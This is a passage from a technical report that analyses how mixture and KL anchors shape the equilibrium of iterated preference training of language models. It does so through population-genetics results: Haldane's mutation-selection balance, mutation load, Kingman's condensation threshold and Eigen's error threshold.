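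No choice of mutation rates reproduces this update. Mutation moves probability from one type to another, so it can bring back a type that has disappeared. If response $y$ has zero probability after selection, a mixture anchor restores it to $a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the same round. Under a KL anchor with $a$ below 1, the new probability includes the factor $p_t(y)^{1-a}$, which is zero, so $y$ stays at zero permanently. The two anchors also treat very small nonzero probabilities differently.

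Suppose two responses were equally likely in the initial model, and one now has probability 0.999. Without selection, a mixture anchor with $a=0.1$ lowers that probability to 0.949 in one round. A KL anchor with the same weight reduces the log-odds from 6.91 to 6.22, which lowers the probability only to 0.998.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simplified model of reinforcement learning with an unreliable answer checker. It treats training as continuous and groups responses into good and bad. If $p$ is the total probability of bad responses and $\ell$ their log-odds against good ones, a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ on the balance between the groups contributes

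$$\dot\ell=-\beta(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \dot p=-\beta\,p(1-p)(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}}).$$

Anchoring pulls the log-odds toward their initial value in proportion to the gap between them. Its pull on the probability is also multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as either group's probability approaches one. Mutation pulls on the probability directly, in proportion to $p_{\text{ref}}-p$, so it remains strong in a nearly collapsed model.

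A closer biological counterpart to the KL anchor is selection that favours rare types. The update can be rewritten as

$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)\,w(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{a}.$$

The last factor raises the fitness of a response that has become rarer than it was in the initial model and lowers the fitness of one that has become more common. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. Each response still produces only copies of itself, without mutation.

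Haldane's formula can therefore be badly wrong for a KL-anchored run. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, with fitnesses 1 and 0.9, and $a=0.02$. The mutation rate into the weaker response would be 0.01, so Haldane's formula predicts that this response will have a 10 percent share. Its share settles at 9.1 percent with a mixture anchor, slightly lower than predicted because some of the weaker response also mutates back, but at only 0.5 percent with a KL anchor.

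### The two anchors compared

Applied to the responses with fitnesses 4, 2 and 1, the formulas give these equilibria:

| Anchor | $a$ | A | B | C | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 1.600 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.263 | 0.382 | 2.328 |
| KL | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 2.765 |
| Mixture | 0.1 | 0.861 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 3.642 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000006 | 3.994 |

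At $a=0.1$, the KL anchor nearly eliminates C, the initial model's most common response, while the mixture anchor keeps it at 8 percent. C remains more common than B under the mixture anchor because the initial model produces C twice as often. Under the KL anchor, B is more common because its higher reward, compounded ten times, far outweighs its lower initial probability.

The difference between the two anchors grows as they weaken. Under a mixture anchor, halving a small $a$ roughly halves the share of each weaker response. Under a KL anchor, halving $a$ squares the factor by which selection has reduced each weaker response relative to the best one. For example, lowering $a$ to 0.05 reduces the ratio of B to A from about 3 in 1,000 to 3 in a million.

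A short training run might not reveal which kind of anchor is at work. With $a=0.1$, A's share grows as follows:

| Round | Mixture anchor | KL anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.448 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.836 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Equilibrium | 0.861 | 0.997 |

After two rounds the models are nearly the same, and after five they could still be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment. By round 10 the mixture-anchored model has almost stopped changing, while the KL-anchored model's distribution is still concentrating.

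Some of the difference at $a=0.5$ comes from the order of the steps. The mixture anchor, as defined above, selects first and blends in the initial model afterwards, whereas the KL anchor blends first and selects afterwards. Either anchor could use either order. A round of KL-penalized training, for instance, could start from a reference that averages probabilities, which would make it a mixture anchor with selection last. A's share at equilibrium would then be:

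| Anchor and last step | $a=0.5$ | $a=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, blending last | 0.355 | 0.861 |
| KL, blending last | 0.250 | 0.994 |
| Mixture, selecting last | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| KL, selecting last | 0.471 | 0.997 |

With the order held the same, the KL anchor limits the concentration of probability more than the mixture anchor does at $a=0.5$, but less at $a=0.1$. The KL anchor is weaker when $a$ is small because its equilibrium depends exponentially on $1/a$.

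### Mutation load

In 1937, two years after his estimate from haemophilia, Haldane calculated how much a population's average fitness suffers from recurring harmful mutations. The American geneticist Hermann Muller later called this cost the mutation load. It is the proportional gap between the average fitness and the best:

$$L=1-\frac{\bar w}{w_{\max}}.$$

In the two-type model, the harmful type has frequency $u/s$ and each carrier loses $s$, so the load is $s\times u/s=u$, regardless of the mutation's severity. With a mutation rate of 1 percent, a type with a 10 percent disadvantage settles at a frequency of 10 percent, and one with a 50 percent disadvantage at 2 percent. Both reduce average fitness by 1 percent, because the milder mutation does less damage to each carrier but persists in more of them.

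A mixture anchor imposes a load of the same kind. Since average fitness exceeds $(1-a)w_{\max}$, as Zhao, Fu and Pham also show, the load is always below $a$. An exact expression follows from the equilibrium formula for the best responses. Let $\pi$ be their total probability in the initial model and $m$ their total probability at equilibrium. Then

$$L=a\,\frac{m-\pi}{m-a\pi}.$$

If the best responses were very rare at first and are now common, $\pi$ is negligible compared with $m$ and the load is almost exactly $a$, regardless of how the rewards of the other responses are distributed. As selection strengthens, $m$ approaches $1-a(1-\pi)$ and the load approaches $a(1-\pi)$, the rate at which the anchor replaces best responses with worse ones. This limit is close to $a$ only if the initial model rarely produced a best response.

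Doubling the selection strength in the example changes the fitnesses from 4, 2 and 1 to 16, 4 and 1. The loads are:

| Anchor | $a$ | Original selection | Doubled selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.5 | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Mixture | 0.1 | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| KL | 0.5 | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.15% | 0.0002% |

The limits for the mixture anchor are 45 and 9 percent. As selection gets stronger, the mixture anchor's load rises slightly, because the weaker responses it keeps adding become less fit relative to A, while the KL anchor's load falls toward zero.

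A developer is likely to care more about reward than about fitness, which depends on the choice of $\eta$. Under a mixture anchor with blending last, a share $a$ of every round's output comes straight from the initial model. Average reward therefore cannot exceed

$$(1-a)\,r_{\max}+a\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[r],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. An anchor of 0.1 gives up at least a tenth of the possible improvement over the initial model, no matter how strong selection is or how long training lasts. If selection comes last instead, it can remove the weaker responses that the anchor has just added, and the remaining loss shrinks as selection strengthens.

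The KL anchor has no such floor. Its equilibrium is the model that $1/a$ unanchored rounds would produce, so the bound Huang and colleagues proved for those rounds applies. Average reward therefore falls short of the maximum by at most $a\log C/\eta$, where $C$ is again the average number of tries the initial model needs to produce a best response. This shortfall goes to zero as $\eta$ grows.

The anchor that causes the load also protects against errors in the reward. The load exists because the model continues to produce responses other than the highest-reward ones, and a mixture anchor keeps the probability of every response $y$ at or above $a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. These lower-reward responses reduce the quality of the output if the reward is accurate, but if it is not, some of them may be better than the ones training favours.

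### A moving reference with moving opponents

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of a KL anchor in preference training. With win rates again in place of reward, and in this report's notation (their $\alpha$ is $1-a$ and their $\beta$ is $\eta$), their update is

$$p_{t+1}(i)\propto p_t(i)^{1-a}\,p_{\text{ref}}(i)^{a}\exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Bigr),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda p_t+(1-\lambda)\nu,$$

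where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$. The opponents come partly from the current model, with weight $\lambda$, and partly from a fixed source, $\nu$. The blend of opponents averages probabilities, but it is not a mixture anchor. The responses from $\nu$ serve only as opponents in comparisons and do not become training examples to imitate, so they affect fitness without returning any probability to lost responses.

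Their main result on collapse, Theorem 14, assumes that judges' preferences are strongly transitive. This means the responses have a consistent ranking, and if A ranks above B and B above C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as the preferences for A over B and for B over C. The theorem also requires each response to do strictly better than the one ranked just below it against at least one opponent. Rankings based on a single reward per response, as in the Bradley-Terry model, satisfy both conditions if no rewards are tied.

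Without an anchor ($a=0$), the top response's probability approaches 1. The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability, eventually falls in every round and approaches zero. With an anchor and some fixed opponents, the theorem states that after enough rounds the top response has probability at least

$$1-\frac{1}{e^{\eta\lambda\delta/(2a)}-1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest gap between consecutive responses when they are ranked by average win rate against opponents from $\nu$. The bound depends on the ratio $\eta\lambda/a$. Collapse is never complete while $a$ is positive, but a large enough ratio can bring the model arbitrarily close to it. The bound is conservative. With $\delta=0.1$, the ratio must reach 48 before the bound guarantees the top response a probability of 90 percent.

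The $\lambda$ in this ratio appears to be a mistake. The update multiplies differences in win rate by $\eta$, but the proof multiplies them by $\eta\lambda$. The corresponding theorem for DPO in the same paper uses $\eta/a$. This matters in practice because, under the stated ratio, drawing more opponents from the current model would always promote collapse. But when Chen and colleagues varied $\lambda$ separately in their simulations, raising it increased the final entropy slightly on average.

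For those simulations they used HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia in which people score responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive tables of preferences and 118 tables with cycles, on which training can oscillate. They excluded the rest.

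They then applied the update 3,000 times to each table, starting from equal probabilities. Across the transitive tables, weakening the anchor or increasing $\eta\lambda$ drove the average final entropy sharply toward zero. They held $\lambda$ at 0.5 in these runs, so the second result shows only the effect of increasing $\eta$. In further runs on an example table, they estimated each win probability from only five simulated comparisons. The model still collapsed when the theory predicted it would, although the timing varied from run to run.

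The equilibrium formula shows why the anchor has such a large effect. In the transitive example table, the best response wins 71 percent of comparisons against opponents drawn evenly from all four responses (counting a comparison with itself as half a win). Two others win 50 percent and the last wins 29 percent. If the opponents stay fixed at this even mix and $\eta=1$, the best response's probability settles at 0.36 for $a=0.5$ and at 0.97 for $a=0.05$.

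These simulations confirm the mathematics on realistic preference patterns, but they do not test language-model training, because they iterate the exact formula on four probabilities without using a neural network or sampling responses.

### Can a diverse reference prevent collapse?

Chen and colleagues argue more broadly from Theorem 14 that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because the influence of any fixed outside source is "geometrically diluted over successive iterations".

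The equilibrium formula contradicts this explanation. After $t$ rounds, the model that training started from contributes to the log-probabilities with weight $(1-a)^t$, which does shrink geometrically. But the anchor $p_{\text{ref}}$ enters again in every round, and its total weight is

$$a\left[1+(1-a)+\dots+(1-a)^{t-1}\right]=1-(1-a)^t.$$

This grows toward 1. In $p^*\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta r/a}$, the reference keeps its full weight however long training continues. The distribution concentrates because $\eta/a$ multiplies the differences in reward, which can then outweigh the differences in $p_{\text{ref}}$.

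The conclusion is correct in the sense that, for any fixed reference that gives the best response some probability, a large enough $\eta/a$ will concentrate the model on that response. But at a given $\eta/a$, whether the model collapses can depend on the reference. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and $\eta/a=10$. If the reference is spread evenly over four responses, the best one ends with a probability of 0.9999. If it is spread evenly over a million, the best one ends with 0.02, because the others together outweigh it. The number of responses therefore appears in the bound of an extended version of Theorem 14 that allows ties below the top response.

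The reference can also break the theorem's stated guarantee. The proof derives a bound on log-odds that includes the log-odds in $p_{\text{ref}}$, then drops that term. This is safe if the reference gives the better response at least as much probability as the worse one, but not if it strongly favours the worse one. Suppose judges prefer the first of two responses 60 percent of the time, with $a=0.1$, $\eta=20$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Theorem 14 guarantees the first response a probability of at least 0.91. The update adds $20\times0.1=2$ to its log-odds in each round, which accumulates to 20 at equilibrium. If its reference probability is one in a billion, its initial log-odds are $-20.7$, so it ends at $-0.7$, a probability of 0.33. The DPO version of the theorem avoids this problem by keeping the reference term.

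All the simulations used four responses and a reference that gave them equal probability, so they could not have shown either effect. A language model can produce far more than four responses to most prompts, and its initial probabilities for them differ by many orders of magnitude. Both differences make the reference more important than the simulations suggest.

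## How weak must the anchor be before responses gather at the highest reward?

A mixture anchor has an ordinary equilibrium at every positive weight, as long as the initial model gives the best responses some probability. If the initial model's responses can have rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum but never reach it, the equilibrium formula can fail once the anchor is weak enough. Part of the probability then gathers ever closer to the maximum, which is called condensation. Kingman's 1978 paper on the house-of-cards model gives the exact point at which condensation begins.

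### Kingman's theorem

Kingman's model applies the mixture anchor's update to an infinite population and tracks only fitness, $x$, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. The mutation rate $b$ takes the place of $a$, and the distribution of mutants' fitness, $q$, takes the place of the distribution of fitness among the initial model's responses:

$$p_{n+1}(dx)=(1-b)\,\frac{x\,p_n(dx)}{\bar w_n}+b\,q(dx).$$

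Here $p_n(dx)$ is the share of generation $n$ with fitness in a small interval around $x$.

Suppose the average fitness has settled at $\bar w$. A family founded by mutants of fitness $x$ then multiplies its share of the population by $(1-b)x/\bar w$ in every generation. Families near the top cannot grow forever, so $\bar w$ cannot be lower than $1-b$. At that lowest value, a family with fitness 1 would exactly hold its share, and a family with fitness $x$ would keep a fraction $x$ of its share each generation. Over all generations, such a family adds up to $1+x+x^2+\dots=1/(1-x)$ times its starting size. All the mutant families together therefore fill a share

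$$T=b\int_0^1\frac{q(dx)}{1-x}$$

of the population. A higher average fitness would shrink every family faster, so $T$ is the most they can fill.

If $T$ is at least 1, there is an average fitness at which the mutant families exactly fill the population, and the equilibrium has the ordinary form. If $T$ is below 1, they leave a gap even at the lowest possible average fitness. Kingman's theorem states that the rest of the population gathers at fitness 1:

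$$p^*(dx)=\frac{b\,q(dx)}{1-x}+(1-T)\,\delta_1(dx),$$

where $\delta_1$ puts all its probability on fitness 1. Because $1-x$ is the selective disadvantage $s$, the first term is Haldane's $u/s$, which is exact here. $T$ is the sum of Haldane's frequencies over all the imperfect types, and the condensate is whatever remains.

Suppose $q(x)=2(1-x)$, so that most mutants have low fitness and only 1 in 10,000 has a fitness above 0.99. The integral is 2, so the threshold is $b=1/2$. With $b=0.2$, $T$ is 0.4, so 60 percent of the population condenses at fitness 1 and the other 40 percent is spread evenly over all fitnesses from 0 to 1. The average fitness is $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$, so the mutation load is 0.2, which equals $b$. With $b=0.6$, nothing condenses and the average fitness is only 0.44.

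These figures describe the population just after mutation. If selection comes last in each round, the threshold is the same but the share of responses at the highest reward is $0.6/0.8$, or 75 percent.

### Why the upper tail matters

The factor $1/(1-x)$ grows without bound as $x$ approaches 1, so $T$ depends heavily on how many mutants are nearly perfect. If $q$ is uniform, the integral is infinite and there is no condensation at any positive $b$. Nearly perfect mutants arrive so often, and their families last so long, that they can fill the population no matter how low the mutation rate is.

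More generally, suppose the chance that a mutant falls within $h$ of the top is $h^\alpha$. The threshold is then

$$b=1-\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for $\alpha$ above 1. The uniform distribution has $\alpha=1$ and the example above has $\alpha=2$. For $\alpha=10$ the threshold is 0.9, so condensation happens unless more than nine tenths of the population mutates in every generation. It may seem odd that making excellent mutants rarer makes condensation easier. But when such mutants are rare, fresh arrivals cannot fill the upper end of the population, and that space goes to a few old families of exceptional fitness.

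A population can also be highly concentrated without condensing. With uniform $q$ and $b=0.1$, 54 percent of the population ends up within 1 percent of the maximum fitness, where only 1 percent of mutants fall. Unlike the distribution of a condensing population, this one eventually stops narrowing.

In preference training with selection strength $\eta$, a response whose reward is $d$ below the maximum has scaled fitness $x=e^{-\eta d}$, so $1-x$ is close to $\eta d$ near the maximum. Changing $\eta$ does not change the exponent $\alpha$ and cannot create or remove a threshold, but a larger $\eta$ raises an existing threshold, so a stronger anchor is needed to prevent condensation. For example, if the initial model's reward shortfalls $d$ have density $2d$ between 0 and 1, the threshold for the anchor weight is about 0.05 at $\eta=0.1$, 0.39 at $\eta=1$ and 0.62 at $\eta=2$.

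A KL anchor has no threshold below which responses suddenly gather at the highest reward. Its equilibrium is an ordinary distribution for every positive $a$, and this distribution narrows smoothly as the anchor weakens.

### How the condensate forms

If neither the starting population nor the mutants include anyone with a fitness of exactly 1, nobody ever has that fitness. The condensate is a group that keeps moving toward it. Dereich and Mörters describe this group as a wave and work out its shape for mutant distributions with $\alpha$ above 1. If $\gamma=1-T$ is the condensate's final share, then after many generations

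$$p_n\!\left(1-\frac{y}{n},\,1\right)\to\frac{\gamma}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\int_0^y z^{\alpha-1}e^{-z}\,dz.$$

The left side is the share of the population within $y/n$ of the top. The right side is $\gamma$ times the cumulative probability of a gamma distribution, a one-humped curve with a long tail on one side. The wave's average distance from the top is $\alpha/n$. In the example with $\alpha=2$, this distance is 0.02 after 100 generations and 0.002 after 1,000.

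The number of mutants at distance $z/n$ from the top is proportional to $z^{\alpha-1}$, and $n$ generations of selection multiply that number by $(1-z/n)^n$, which is close to $e^{-z}$. The wave's shape is therefore approximately proportional to $z^{\alpha-1}e^{-z}$. Nearly all of the wave descends from mutants of the earliest generations, because the descendants of later mutants have not had enough time to grow in number.

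Progress is slower here than in the earlier examples. With a short list of responses, an unanchored round shrinks each weaker response's share relative to the best one's by a constant factor. Here, halving the remaining distance to the highest reward takes as many generations as have already passed.

Dereich and Mörters assume that nearly perfect individuals are much rarer in the starting population than among mutants. That assumption excludes a run that starts from its own anchor, where the two distributions are the same. Their result should still hold in that case, because the starting population only adds a term with the same gamma shape to the calculation.

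They also conjecture that the same wave appears in many other systems where something like selection competes with something like mutation. The name "condensation" comes from one possible example, the Bose-Einstein condensate, in which a large fraction of the atoms in a very cold gas settle into the lowest energy state. *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* (2016) proves that condensation also occurs without Kingman's infinite, deterministic population, in a growing population where births are random and individuals never die.

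### Mutation rates that vary

Developers can vary the share of initial-model data from round to round. Yuan (2019), in *Kingman's House-of-Cards model*, compares a constant mutation rate with rates drawn independently each generation from a distribution with the same average. The varying rates give a lower average fitness and, where condensation occurs, a smaller condensate on average.

One reason is that a family's growth depends on the product of the factors $1-b_n$ over the generations, and variation in $b_n$ around the same average lowers that product. If $b_n$ is 0 or 0.4 with equal chance, its average is 0.2. But mutation typically multiplies the size of an unmutated family by $\sqrt{1\times0.6}\approx0.775$ per generation, compared with 0.8 for a constant rate of 0.2.

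The result changes if the rate is chosen at random once and then stays fixed. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* proves that the average condensate is then at least as large as the condensate under a constant rate equal to the average. With $q(x)=2(1-x)$, a rate of 0.5 gives no condensate. If the rate is instead 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, 0.2 gives a condensate of 60 percent and 0.8 gives none, so the average is 30 percent.

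A developer who varies the anchor's strength randomly from round to round should therefore see less condensation than one who holds it at the average. However, there is no general criterion for exactly when condensation begins. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* leaves this open when the highest fitness in the starting population equals the highest fitness among the mutants, which is the case when a run starts from its own anchor.

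### The same condition in model retraining

Zhao, Fu and Pham, in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, need a condition on the anchor for training with a mixture anchor and unlimited candidates. Let $Q(y)$ be the fitness of response $y$ and $Q_*$ the highest fitness. Their Assumption A3 is

$$a>\left(\int\frac{Q_*}{Q_*-Q(y)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,dy\right)^{-1}.$$

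Writing $x$ for $Q(y)/Q_*$ and $q$ for the distribution of $x$ under the initial model turns this into

$$a\int_0^1\frac{q(dx)}{1-x}>1.$$

Kingman's condition for an equilibrium without a condensate is the same, except that it also allows equality. At equality, the mutant families exactly fill the population, and the condensate has size zero.

This section compares two published formulas. Zhao, Fu and Pham do not cite Kingman, and they introduce A3 for a different purpose, to ensure that their equilibrium formula defines a proper probability distribution.

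Above the threshold, they prove that there is a single equilibrium and, under mild further conditions, that training converges to it. They do not say what happens below it, but Kingman's theorem covers that case for a run that starts from the initial model, so that $p_0=p_{\text{ref}}$. According to Yuan, Kingman proved convergence for any starting population whose highest fitness is 1. Hénard (2024), in *Another path to Kingman model for the balance between mutation and selection*, gives a simpler proof for any starting population whose highest fitness is at least that of the mutants. A run that starts from $p_{\text{ref}}$ meets Hénard's condition because the two highest fitnesses are equal.

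Hénard's proof, which builds on Yuan's work, bounds the average fitness using two simpler populations. In the one that gives the upper bound, every individual starts at the maximum fitness. Its average fitness falls toward a limit and is never below that of the population of interest. In the one that gives the lower bound, any individual or mutant with fitness above a chosen cutoff has its fitness lowered to the cutoff. Below the threshold, raising the cutoff toward 1 closes the gap between the two bounds, so the average fitness converges to $1-b$. Convergence of the fitness distribution then follows.

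So if $a$ is below the threshold, a share

$$1-a\int_0^1\frac{q(dx)}{1-x}$$

of the model's probability condenses at the highest reward. The limiting fitness distribution depends on where training started only through the highest fitness available at the start.

The theorem covers only fitness, so it doesn't determine which responses make up the condensate. But if training starts from $p_{\text{ref}}$, responses of equal fitness keep their initial proportions relative to one another, as they do without an anchor. After many rounds, the condensate resembles a sample of the initial model's responses whose rewards fall in a very narrow band just below the maximum.

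### A finite list of responses has no sharp threshold

Condensation in Kingman's sense requires $q$ to give zero probability to a fitness of exactly 1. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so at least one of them has the highest reward, and the model almost always gives it nonzero probability. For that response $1/(1-x)$ is infinite, so the integral is infinite too. As Zhao, Fu and Pham note, A3 then holds for every positive $a$.

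Probability still gathers at the top under a weak anchor. It now belongs to the best response itself, and the amount changes smoothly with $a$. To see how smoothly, suppose the initial model gives a single best response probability $\pi$, and the fitnesses of all its other responses follow $q(x)=2(1-x)$. The equilibrium share at the top is then:

| Anchor weight | $\pi=0$ (Kingman) | $\pi$ = one in a million | $\pi$ = one in a thousand |
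|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.19% | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.0006% | 0.61% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.0002% | 0.17% |

If the best response is as rare as one in a thousand, the change around $a=0.5$ is visibly gradual. If it is as rare as one in a million, raising the anchor weight from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts its share by a factor of about 30,000, which a developer adjusting the anchor could easily mistake for a true threshold. The best response to an open-ended prompt may well be even rarer, so Kingman's formula can be a good approximation even though its central assumption is false for a language model.

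### Picking from K candidates

Kingman's theorem and A3 both assume that a response's fitness is fixed. When judges pick from $K$ candidates, it changes with the model, and the convergence proof of Zhao, Fu and Pham then requires

$$a>1-\frac{1}{K},$$

or more than half of the training data from the initial model if judges pick from pairs.

The proof measures the distance between two models by total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. If two models are at distance $D$, we can coordinate a draw from each so that the two responses differ with probability $D$. Across $K$ such pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most $KD$. If all the candidates match, the judges' picks can match too. The selected distributions are therefore at most $KD$ apart, and blending both with the same initial model multiplies that distance by $1-a$.

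Each round thus multiplies the distance by at most $\rho=K(1-a)$, which is below 1 exactly when $a$ exceeds $1-1/K$. In that case, any two runs with the same anchor draw closer each round and converge to the same equilibrium, whatever models they started from.

The same quantity limits the damage from small errors in the reward. If no reward is wrong by more than $\theta$, then after any number of rounds the model is within

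$$\frac{\theta\rho}{4(1-\rho)}$$

of where the correct rewards would have taken it. With pairs and $a=0.6$, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the bound is simply $\theta$. Errors of up to 0.05 can move the probability of any set of responses by at most 5 percentage points.

This stability comes at a high price. Selection among $K$ candidates multiplies a response's probability by at most $K$, so after blending,

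$$p_{t+1}(y)\le a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)+K(1-a)\,p_t(y).$$

When $K(1-a)$ is below 1, selection cannot make up for the share that the anchor replaces, so no rare response can spread by selection alone. For a run that starts from the initial model, adding up the contributions from all rounds gives

$$p_t(y)\le\frac{a}{1-K(1-a)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

With pairs and $a=0.6$, no response can exceed three times its initial probability. An excellent response that starts at one in a thousand stays below three in a thousand, however long training lasts. So the condition that guarantees convergence also prevents much of what developers train for.

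Suppose this answer wins 90 percent of comparisons against every other response, and the others are evenly matched with each other. With $a=0.6$, its probability settles at 0.0021. With $a=0.1$, its probability grows by a factor of $0.9\times2\times0.9=1.62$ per round while it is rare, and settles at 0.86. The answer can spread when rare only if $a$ is below 0.44. The general limit of 0.5 is higher because it allows for a response that wins every time.

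Zhao, Fu and Pham leave open whether training converges when $a$ is at or below $1-1/K$. With only two levels of reward and judges who agree, training converges for any $K$ and any positive $a$, provided the initial model gives the better responses some probability. The better responses' share after the next round is an increasing function of their current share, with a slope that never rises. The function is above 0 at a share of 0 and below 1 at a share of 1. Exactly one share therefore stays the same from round to round, and training moves steadily toward it. With three or more levels of reward, a single number no longer describes the model, so this argument fails.

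The condition also becomes stricter as $K$ grows, yet with unlimited candidates and a finite list of responses, any positive anchor is enough for convergence. Zhao, Fu and Pham note this contrast and leave the exact dependence on $K$ as an open problem. In the unlimited case, training converges even though selection can multiply a rare response many times over in a single round. This suggests that $1-1/K$ is the limit of this method of proof, not the point where training becomes unstable.

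## Can an anchor be strong enough to erase what training found?

A strong enough mixture anchor can erase the best response training has found if the initial model almost never produces it. The German chemist Manfred Eigen derived the condition for this in 1971 while studying the origin of life. A KL anchor can also suppress a rare response, often at a much lower weight, but the change is gradual.

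### Eigen's error threshold

Eigen considered molecules that copy themselves imperfectly. Each molecule is a sequence of $N$ sites, and copying changes each site with a small probability $u$, independently of the others. A whole sequence is therefore copied without change with probability $Q=(1-u)^N$. Over time the population becomes a cloud of related sequences, which Eigen and Peter Schuster called a quasispecies. Wilke (2005) shows in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that this theory is mathematically the same as mutation-selection balance, although the two developed largely separately.

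In the simplest case, one sequence has fitness $\sigma$ (sigma) and all the others have fitness 1. Let $x$ be the frequency of the best sequence, and ignore the rare mutations that recreate it from other sequences. Average fitness is $1+(\sigma-1)x$, so in the next generation

$$x'=\frac{\sigma Q\,x}{1+(\sigma-1)x}.$$

At equilibrium the denominator must equal $\sigma Q$, which gives

$$x^*=\frac{\sigma Q-1}{\sigma-1}.$$

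This is positive only if $\sigma Q>1$. The best sequence persists only if its perfect copies outnumber the offspring of an average competitor. Since $Q$ is close to $e^{-uN}$, the condition limits the length of the sequence:

$$N<\frac{\ln\sigma}{u}.$$

The error threshold is the error rate at which the best sequence disappears. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) gives an example with $\sigma=10$ and $N=100$, where the threshold is about 2.3 percent per site. The derivation of the threshold ignores some mutations, but a numerical solution that includes them changes sharply at almost the same error rate. Above that rate, all sequences are nearly equally common.

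Raising the fitness $\sigma$ from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, the same gain as halving the error rate. Domingo and Perales (2019), in *Viral quasispecies*, give an error rate of about one in 10,000 per site for Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. With $\sigma=10$, that rate would allow about 23,000 sites. Known RNA viruses have between 1,800 and 33,000 sites.

### The threshold for a mixture anchor

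Under a mixture anchor, $1-a$ plays the part of $Q$ if the initial model hardly ever produces the best response. The best response's equilibrium share is then

$$m=\frac{\sigma(1-a)-1}{\sigma-1}=1-\frac{a}{a_c},\qquad a_c=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

The share falls linearly as the anchor strengthens and reaches zero at $a_c$. *Error threshold in simple landscapes* plots the same line for Eigen's model, with the chance of at least one copying error in place of $a$.

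If the best response's reward is $\Delta$ higher than the others, then $\sigma=e^{\eta\Delta}$. With $\eta=1$, the threshold is 0.63 for an advantage of 1 but only 0.095 for an advantage of 0.1. An anchor weight of 0.1 therefore leaves large improvements mostly intact but erases small ones unless the initial model already produced them fairly often.

Kingman's theorem gives the same threshold. Suppose the initial model never produces the best response, but an earlier run without an anchor has found it. On Kingman's scale the best response has fitness 1 and everything from the initial model has fitness $1/\sigma$. His integral is then

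$$\int\frac{q(dx)}{1-x}=\frac{1}{1-1/\sigma}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1},$$

so a share can gather at the top only if $a<1-1/\sigma$. The size of that share is $1-a\sigma/(\sigma-1)$, which is Eigen's formula again.

Learned behaviour is therefore lost at the same anchor strength, $a_c$, at which collapse begins. Strengthening the anchor past $a_c$ loses the best response, while weakening it past $a_c$ lets probability start to gather on that response. Full collapse requires a much weaker anchor, since the best response reaches 90 percent only when $a$ is a tenth of $a_c$.

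The limit of $1-1/K$ in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* is also an error threshold, because a rare response that wins every comparison among $K$ candidates has fitness $K$ relative to the others.

Varying the anchor makes learned behaviour easier to lose. Yuan analyses the case where all mutants have the same lower fitness and the mutation rate varies randomly. The best type then survives if $\ln\sigma$ plus the average of $\ln(1-a)$ is positive. Suppose a developer uses a weight of 0.99 in one randomly chosen round in ten, and no anchor otherwise. With $\eta=1$, this schedule erases reward advantages below 0.46, while a constant anchor with the same average weight erases only those below 0.10.

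### What remains above the threshold

*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes a population beyond the error threshold as no longer subject to natural selection. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, argue that selection still acts there, favouring the type with the highest *effective* fitness, meaning fitness times the probability of accurate copying. They count all sequences other than the best one as a single type, which loses almost nothing to mutation because its mutants nearly always belong to the same type. Past the threshold, its effective fitness is higher than that of the best sequence. In their account, the population spreads out evenly only because Eigen's simple case gives all these other sequences the same fitness.

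An example with a mixture anchor supports their reading. Suppose half of the initial model's responses have fitness 1 and half have fitness 2, and training has found a response with fitness 4. Kingman's integral gives a threshold of $a=0.6$, above which the new response disappears. At $a=0.7$ it is lost, but selection still raises the share of responses with fitness 2 from 50 to 57 percent. Good alternatives also make the best response easier to lose. If all the initial responses had fitness 1, the threshold would be 0.75.

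Wilke argues that no error threshold exists if some types are lethal, because lethal types cannot compete with the best one. In biology, this claim depends on the model. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, find a threshold in a two-type model where every mutant of the weaker type dies. A mixture anchor can also have a threshold when some responses have zero fitness. If half of the initial responses have zero fitness and the rest have half the best response's fitness, the threshold is two thirds. The threshold vanishes only if selection discards everything except the best response, which then keeps a share of $1-a$.

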